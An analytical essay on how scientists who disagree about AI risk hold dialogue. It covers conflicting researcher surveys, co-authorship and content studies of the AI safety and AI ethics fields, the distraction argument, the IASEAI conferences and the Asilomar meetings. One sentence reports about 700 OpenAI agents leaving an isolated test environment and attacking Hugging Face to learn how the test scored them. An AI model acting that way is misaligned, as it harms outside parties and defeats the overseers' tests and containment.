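# Dialogue among scientists who disagree about AI risk: how it is organised and how sponsors affect it

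## What AI researchers disagree about and what dialogue can achieve

AI researchers disagree about which risks AI brings, how large they are and what governments and companies should do about them. Some of the dispute is between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, which have largely separate authors. AI safety is research on how to prevent serious accidents, misuse and loss of human control over AI systems, often with future systems in mind. AI ethics deals with harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and unaccountable power, mostly from systems already in use. Researchers also divide into "concerned" ones, who give a substantial probability to a catastrophe caused by AI, and "sceptical" ones, who give it a very low probability or reject the estimate altogether. Scientists on different sides of both disputes have tried to talk to each other through closed conferences, public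 debates, forecasting exercises, joint experiments and meetings between rival states. How much such dialogue can settle depends first on what the participants disagree about.

### The main positions

Researchers who worry about AI risk mostly fear a loss of control. Companies and governments are giving more work to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and an agent may take dangerous steps to reach a goal that people gave it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, describes a steady handover of power as AI automates more of the economy. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further, saying in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong".

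Some of these researchers estimate the risk in numbers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they cannot control. Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These percentages are hard to compare because Hubinger's covers ten years, Irving's has no date, and Williams's assumes neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano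 now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Other researchers, many of them in AI ethics, put present harms first. They argue that discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to labour rights already affect people, and that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from these harms. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, calls vague extinction scenarios a smokescreen in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

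Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold that AI is a "normal technology". Toner (2025) writes in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that they expect it to follow the path of earlier technologies and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. If AI stays a tool, the danger lies in who uses it, what they use it for, and ordinary malfunctions, and there is less reason to worry that the system will have goals of its own.

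Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the takeover scenarios outright. Toner reports him as arguing that future systems will stay under control because people set their objectives and guardrails and the systems cannot deviate from them. Current systems can deviate from theirs. In July 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them. The incident does not refute LeCun's claim, which is about future designs, but it does mean he has to explain what will be different about them. He told TVW that his own biggest fear is that a few actors will capture AI and with it everyone's information.

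### Four kinds of disagreement

Put two of these people in a room and they may be arguing about four different things at once.

Researchers may differ over facts and forecasts. Toner's example is a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed people on a set of tasks, then measured the length of task that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate. As of May 2025, that length was doubling about every seven months. Some readers extend the curve and expect AI to do tasks that take people a month by 2030. Others point out that a 50% success rate is of little practical use, and that the tasks cover only software and reasoning problems, without the context of a real job. Both camps accept the data. They can settle this kind of dispute by waiting to see whether the forecast comes true, or by repeating the measurement at a 90% or 99% success rate.

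Disagreements about standards of evidence are harder to resolve through dialogue. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. This third group declines to give any forecast, which is different from giving a low one, and another forecast will not change their minds until both sides agree on what would count as grounds for one.

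Researchers also disagree about values. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that AI safety has put speculative long-term risks ahead of risks that are more immediate and unequally distributed. Even if both sides assigned the same probability to every harm, they could still disagree about whether a harm counts for more because it falls on people who are already worse off, or because it would affect everyone and be irreversible. Measurement cannot settle this disagreement, but discussion can make it explicit, since people often mistake it for a disagreement about forecasts.

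People who share the fear can also disagree about policy. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks this is too little, that the companies overstate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own.

### What surveys of researchers show

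Evidence of how common these positions are usually comes from two large surveys, which seem to contradict each other. A team at University College London (UCL) ran one, and AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has run the other survey four times since 2016. The figures below come from O'Donovan and colleagues, except those for the latest AI Impacts survey, which come from a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

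| | UCL | AI Impacts, latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | June–July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Published | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Invited | 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints from 2020–2024 | 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 |
| Answers analysed | 4,260 (3,718 to the open question) | 1,580 |
| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
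| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

AI Impacts' median had been 5% a year earlier. Of the latest respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, about a quarter gave at least 25%, and a quarter gave 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. No single worry dominated in the UCL survey. Malicious use led with 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

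Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the surveys asked different questions. The UCL question required respondents to rank their concerns and recorded only the top one, while AI Impacts asked about the size of one particular risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but worries more about deepfakes would count as worried about extinction in the AI Impacts survey and unworried in the UCL one. AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. When its respondents rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, they put them in much the same order as the UCL respondents did. Portfolio reports that 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern and 77% the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

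The 3% also depends on how the UCL coders defined their categories. They sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Besides "existential risk", these included "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together the five cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall under several. Karanam, the team's main coder, concedes part of this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Merging related categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of bad, excessive or uncritical use.

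O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology goes further than their data. A researcher can worry most about misuse and still expect superintelligence, and 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across intellectual work) is inevitable, though the survey did not define the term. Those who agreed worried about existential risk or alignment more often than those who did not (5% against 1%). They were also keener to develop AI as quickly as possible, which does not fit a division into two camps.

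AI Impacts has drawn more criticism, most of it about the 2023 edition of its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them start from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Van Erven took part but regretted it because the survey specified no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which back a movement that ranks AI among the existential threats to humanity.

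Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her best argument is that the result cannot be explained by worried researchers volunteering to answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median as everyone else. She also responds to complaints about framing, pointing out that her team asks similar questions in several versions and that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. Dietterich's complaint about built-in assumptions does not apply to the extinction question, whose wording does not require respondents to assume that smarter-than-human machines will exist.

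Her defence of the response rate is weaker. She compares the 15% response rate of her 2023 edition with 4% for UCL's survey. But the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% is roughly the share of UCL's invitations that led to an analysed response. Counting everyone who started, UCL's rate was 7.6%, and the rate for AI Impacts' latest edition fell to about 10%.

Grace responds to concerns about funding by saying that money for this work is easy to find, so nobody needs to please a donor, and that much of it goes to paying respondents about $50 each to reduce bias. This addresses the suspicion that somebody deliberately skewed the results. It doesn't address the milder possibility that funders affect which questions researchers are paid to ask, which could happen without any dishonesty and also matters for dialogue.

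Grace acknowledges that answers change with the wording. In the latest edition, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while the date for full automation of all occupations was 2098, and the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. In a separate study, respondents who first saw examples of rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower, though Grace doubts that this effect is general. It is also unclear how much of the 10% refers to literal extinction rather than severe disempowerment. She warns that people may shorten the result to a "risk of extinction", and Scher did this when he told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". It is safest to conclude only that many researchers do not consider the risk negligible, because the figure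 is a very poor measure of the risk itself.

A third design asks experts to rate many risks, rather than to name one worry in an open question or estimate the probability of one given outcome. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The five harms the experts expected to be most severe over five years included concerns from both fields: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than extinction.

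Both big surveys predate the incidents and resignations of 2026, and both reached few people at the leading AI companies. In the only poll from this autumn, the online publication Cybernews questioned just 103 researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems.

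Researchers can agree on measures without agreeing on probabilities. In the latest edition of AI Impacts' survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, far more than shared any one estimate of the danger. The same respondents were almost evenly split on the pace of development. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic with faster development, 34% with slower development, and 29% with the current speed.

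### What makes a dialogue scientist-led

A dialogue is scientist-led when scientists choose the agenda, the participants and the wording of any resulting document. Companies make those choices in an industry forum, where the researchers who attend speak as employees, and governments make them in diplomacy. The same scientist may take part in all three settings and be free to say different things in each.

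Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes the case for letting scientists run the exchange. Governments define "safety" by their own political values (China, for example, defines it in terms of sovereignty and social stability), and politicians are under pressure to sound certain. Scientists are more used to stating uncertainty and taking criticism. The article concedes that some scientists bring political bias with them, and that policymakers can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise. Arrangements in which governments and scientists share control are also common. For example, governments may decide when to commission a report and leave the wording to scientists.

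Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. This lets an employee of an AI company voice doubts that her employer would not want published. But it also prevents outsiders from checking who conceded which points.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts from different countries Track 2. The meetings between US and Chinese officials in spring 2024 were Track 1. A dialogue in Beijing that March, where Western and Chinese AI scientists discussed "red lines" for AI, fits Track 2. Because people on Track 2 cannot commit their governments to anything, they can try out ideas that no official could yet propose.

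### Four tests for a dialogue

The same four questions apply to all these forms of dialogue, from a private conference to a government-commissioned assessment. Did the participants really disagree? Did they come to understand each other? Did anyone change their view? Did the dialogue lead to a joint product or action?

Organisers can fail to bring together people who disagree simply through their choice of participants. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania, it admitted that it had recruited them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are useful testimony, but a meeting of the same people would have had little disagreement to resolve. Inviting scientists of many nationalities is not enough by itself either, since scientists from thirty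 countries may hold the same opinion about risk.

Whether participants understand each other better after a dialogue is harder to observe than whether they attended. Good evidence would be that a participant can state an opponent's position in terms the opponent accepts, or that two participants can name the question their disagreement depends on. Friendly remarks at the closing dinner are poor evidence. A dialogue can improve understanding without changing anyone's opinion, and when the dispute is about values, that may be the most it can achieve.

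To tell whether dialogue changed people's views, someone has to record their opinions before and after it and allow for everything else that happened in between. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey doubled between two editions without any organised dialogue, so a shift of that size among conference guests would not by itself show that the conference caused it.

A joint statement or action is the easiest result of dialogue to verify, but it is easy to overrate. People can sign a statement because they already agreed or because it is vague enough to suit everyone. A joint result is better evidence that dialogue helped if the statement includes a claim that some signatories would earlier have refused to endorse, or if the parties had no other reason to take the action.

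## How separate AI safety and AI ethics research are

AI safety and AI ethics researchers often study the same systems and criticise the same companies, but they mostly publish in different places and with different people. Two recent studies tried to measure this separation by counting who writes papers with whom and scoring what each field writes about the other. Both found a wide gap, though part of it comes from how they sorted the papers and authors.

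### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"). They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed.

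Roytburg and Miller used these papers to build an author network, which links people who wrote a paper together, and a paper network, which links papers that share an author. They left people with only one paper out of the author network because including them would have made it too sparse to analyse. That left 4,564 people.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. The three safety authors have all written with each other, which makes three links. Dee has written with Eli, Eli has written with Fay, and Cal has written with Dee, which makes three more. Five of the six links stay within a group, so homophily is 83%. Three of the four links that involve a safety author stay within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics author stay within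 ethics (67%). The overall figure is higher than both because the link between Cal and Dee is included in each field's calculation but counted only once in the total.

The real author network looks almost the same, with homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. In the paper network, homophily is 71.2%. Papers are less divided than authors because an author who writes a safety paper with one team and an ethics paper with another connects the two papers, even if the teams never meet.

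Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two kinds of randomised network, called null models, to find out how much homophily chance would produce. One kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom they were linked to. Shuffling the labels would give an average homophily of 40% in the six-person example, and about 50% in a large network with two equal groups. The real network was clearly more divided than either null model.

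However, shuffling labels underestimates how much homophily would arise by chance, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. If two people write a paper on reward hacking, that paper links them and also makes each look like a safety author. Some homophily would therefore appear even if researchers chose their topics without regard to field. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' topics and then recompute the authors' labels.

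Of the 4,564 authors, 51% work on both topics. The three published percentages are consistent only if every link is one of the three types in the example, which leaves no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller can't have left these authors out, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never share a paper (its keywords would count towards both labels). They must have assigned each mixed author to one side or the other. The 83.1% therefore describes a network in which half the people had some claim to belong to both groups.

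That half is uncertain because the keywords are crude. "Interpretability" and "validation" count as safety terms and "transparency" as an ethics term, so a paper on fairness that mentions validation is classed as mixed. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords identified 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model filtered out most of the irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched one human annotator's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. But it was used only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and the safety and ethics scores still came from the keywords.

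Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of those chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors rather than from the divide between the fields. The study also claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers.

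When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose to 85.8%. Removing the top 400 raised it to 90.7%, which suggests that these people have a disproportionate share of the links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller's null models don't support their conclusion that the connection is exceptionally fragile. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains running through the top 5% fell to 50.8%, and with shuffled labels it fell to 47.5%.

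Distances in the co-authorship network also suggest a moderate separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were assigned at random. The share is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

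### What the fields write about each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026, later revised) looks at the content of 3,555 papers, because people can argue with each other's work without writing a paper together. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

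The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, from never mentioning them (1) to making them its central topic (4). Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A paper that stays within its own framing, or treats the other field only as an opponent, gets 1. A paper that argues explicitly that the concerns are connected gets 3, and one that builds a joint framework gets 4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement.

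| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Description | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Does not take up the other field's positions | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Accepts the other field's concerns without debating them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on shared problems and states openly which differences remain | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

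Ethics papers accounted for 26 of the 32 confrontations, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers accounted for 38 of the 59 cases of critical bridging. They also mentioned ethics research more often than ethics papers mentioned safety research, though mostly in passing. These counts exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

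"Disengagement" is too strong a word for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can also score low because it is about something else. Someone proving a theorem about reward learning may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, but it is impossible to tell whether this is unusual without a comparable figure for two neighbouring fields on good terms. The coexistence label has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe such papers as acknowledging the other side only rhetorically, yet to get a high integration score, a paper has to argue that the two fields' concerns are connected.

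The model's scores are also questionable. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own if they found the reasons persuasive. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check on the model.

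Their sample also included all 172 papers that the model had first placed in a rare mode but only 100 of the more than 3,300 others. Even if the model had been right about all 100, an error rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. That would be about 100 of the disengaged papers, more than all the critical bridging papers the study found. An error of that size might change the ranking of the three rare modes, but disengagement would still be above 90%.

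Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review, to avoid double counting and unreviewed work. But much of AI safety research appears only as preprints and blog posts, so they missed safety researchers who rarely submit to conferences and who may be the most isolated. This could make the fields look closer than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but had to choose which laboratories and people to take them from, while for ethics they relied on two conferences. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging the fields. Excluding it could make the fields look further apart than they are.

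Papers that engage with the other field discuss values more often than those that don't. About 31% of the papers in both critical bridging and radical confrontation address normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. The two fields disagree over whether it makes sense to turn contested human values into a single target for an AI system. None of the 91 papers that engage with the other field deals with adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail), which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

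### The distraction argument

Some ethics researchers keep their distance from AI safety because they believe it harms their cause. They argue that talk of extinction diverts attention, money and talent from present harms (the distraction argument).

The argument became prominent in 2023, after well-known AI scientists had publicly warned of catastrophe. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to present problems. An editorial in Nature the same year argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages states to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned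 whether those who had signed a statement on extinction really thought the danger was close. If they did, it argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question each step of the argument that talk of extinction creates hype which distracts people from present harms. The argument requires that the hype grew, that talk of extinction caused it, and that the hype then reduced work on present harms. The second step is doubtful because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument about executives more plausible. Company leaders who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms, though whether talk of extinction made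 those leaders prominent is a separate question.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on public opinion, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Before rating different outcomes of AI, some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whichever items they had read.

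One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants could rate every risk highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Policy from the autumn of 2023 offers mixed evidence on this. President Biden's executive order on AI covered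 discrimination, privacy and job losses, whereas the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later concentrated on catastrophic risks.

A different reply is that the two kinds of risk need not compete. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing both, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* holds that one worry about AI tends to strengthen others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by present systems can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, some work on present harms also reduces the danger of catastrophe. Combining the causes may also make tactical sense. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a communications agency, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public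 mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

None of these replies fully settles whether a researcher's grant application failed because a safety project was funded instead. To find out, someone would have to follow funders' budgets over several years and estimate what they would otherwise have paid for.

### Reasons to stay separate

A lack of exchange between the two fields would not in itself be a reason to merge them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging but also give arguments against it. Separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry without diluting them in a forced synthesis. Disengagement lets researchers concentrate on concrete work and may protect their funding from political polarisation. Confrontation can show whose evidence counts as authoritative and who decides which problems deserve funding. Where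 the fields propose incompatible measures, a joint position may only hide a conflict of values.

Separation also means that researchers in one field may rediscover what the other already knows, and that a safeguard designed by one can cause harm that the other would have noticed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that some methods for reducing toxic language make models biased against marginalised groups. This is a good reason to cooperate on particular problems, but a weaker reason to seek agreement on which risks matter most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limit their own proposal to shared problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies can be brought together. They suggest methods such as workshops and joint tests in which opponents work out their disagreement in a structured way.

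### Shared venues and the IASEAI

The FAccT and AIES conferences mainly serve AI ethics researchers, and according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. The most ambitious attempt at a venue for both fields is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), an independent non-profit that connects experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry. It held its first conference at the OECD in Paris on 6–7 February 2025, just before the governments' AI Action Summit there. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

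The second conference took place in Paris on 24–26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The German research centre DFKI helped run a workshop there on working across disciplines, and AAAI, a scientific association for AI, publishes the accepted papers. Formal proceedings matter because academics need publications for their careers and can struggle to publish work that falls between two fields.

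Safety and ethics researchers can share a venue without exchanging ideas. Roytburg and Miller, who welcome the association, point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They would like joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

For *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through the IASEAI's second conference, and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly studied why there is so little research with human participants in this area, but the answers also help explain why safety and ethics researchers cooperate so little. Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Several interviewees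 thought the conference leaned towards safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how severe four risk scenarios were, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. They differed more over evidence. Sociotechnical researchers had a stronger preference for studying people directly, while technical researchers were less familiar with qualitative methods and sometimes distrusted them. Bo and colleagues did not divide respondents into safety and ethics camps, so the results can't show that those two camps agree. But they do suggest that some of the conflict is about what counts as a good study, at least among people willing to attend a joint conference.

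Money and supervision make such disagreements harder to overcome. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to research with people, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of human–AI interaction that would have cost $300,000. Junior researchers said their advisers discouraged such work, and one was trying to fit social questions into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research. Others said they did not know whom to contact in the other discipline.

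The sample came largely from a conference dedicated to bringing the fields together, so it probably understates the resistance elsewhere. It also included few people from industry, whose laboratories strongly influence what the field studies. Some of these relatively willing participants still feared that unification from above would let the dominant group decide which methods are accepted. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which technical researchers add a few human participants to a study to make it look better grounded than it is. A joint conference could have the same effect if organisers invite ethics researchers but let safety researchers choose the questions and standards.

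## Closed conferences, agreed principles and open letters

The organisers of a closed conference have more power over its outcome than those of a public one, because they choose the guests as well as the questions. Scientists have used such meetings since the 1970s to agree on rules or principles for new technologies. More recently, AI researchers have often circulated an open letter without holding a meeting first. Both methods produce a signed text, which outsiders tend to read as the opinion of the field.

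### From the guest list to the signatures

A convener first chooses the participants, which can determine much of the outcome, since people who already agree will produce an agreed text. The convener then sets the confidentiality rules. If the meeting is private, outsiders can't tell whether the critics who attended changed their minds or just stopped objecting.

Whoever then writes the draft largely decides what the agreement will be about, because people find it easier to improve a sentence on the page than to notice a missing topic.

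The convener also needs a rule for which sentences stay in the statement. Suppose she invites 100 people and keeps every sentence that at least 90 of them support. Twelve sceptics who vote together can block any sentence about catastrophe, but if she invites only eight, the same sentence can pass with 92% support. A high threshold protects a minority only if the convener has invited enough of its members. Voting on each sentence separately can also produce a list that no participant fully agrees with. If ten sentences each lose the votes of a different ten people, all ten pass, but every participant has rejected one of them.

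Some conveners adopt principles without a vote. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, a secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among more than 100 experts. Readers don't learn how many of the experts agreed.

The last step is to collect signatures. The published list names only supporters, so readers cannot tell whether someone who is not listed read the text and refused to sign or never received it.

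### Asilomar 1975

Molecular biologists provided the model. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes, a group around Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in July 1974 calling for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment and a meeting to discuss the hazards. Three working groups assessed those hazards before the meeting.

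About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in February 1975. In *Money and murder*, the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) says they were mostly American scientists, with representatives from companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. They agreed on safety rules that are still in force in the United States and have influenced regulation elsewhere. *CRISPR as agent* singles out the four levels of physical containment, which scientists were to match to the risk of each experiment.

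The participants disagreed. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the geneticists James Watson and Joshua Lederberg opposed both the pause and issuing any declaration. If the immunologist Niels Jerne had attended, he might have strengthened their side enough to undermine the agreement, but he apparently missed the meeting because he was ill.

Critics object that the organisers got agreement by narrowing the question to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the meeting left out genetic intervention in humans and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, 2025). The organisers also deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda (Cobb, reported by Biosafety Now).

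Many of the organisers came to agree that the agenda had been narrow, though not that this was a fault. Twenty-five years after the meeting, one of the four non-scientists who had attended brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), this participant reports that they agreed the meeting had succeeded only because its agenda was narrow. This defence is reasonable, since biologists with opposite opinions about altering human genes could still agree on how to seal a laboratory.

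The agreement didn't settle the matter outside the conference. Legislators wanted to control the research, and activists and some scientists wanted to ban it. By 1977 Berg was calling the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. The narrow question also dominated the American debate that followed. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how accidental release and regulation displaced the ethics of engineering human beings, the central issue at the start of the decade.

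### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar in February 2009 after months of discussion by email and phone. AAAI had asked them to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about AI, which suggests it had some expectation of what they would find.

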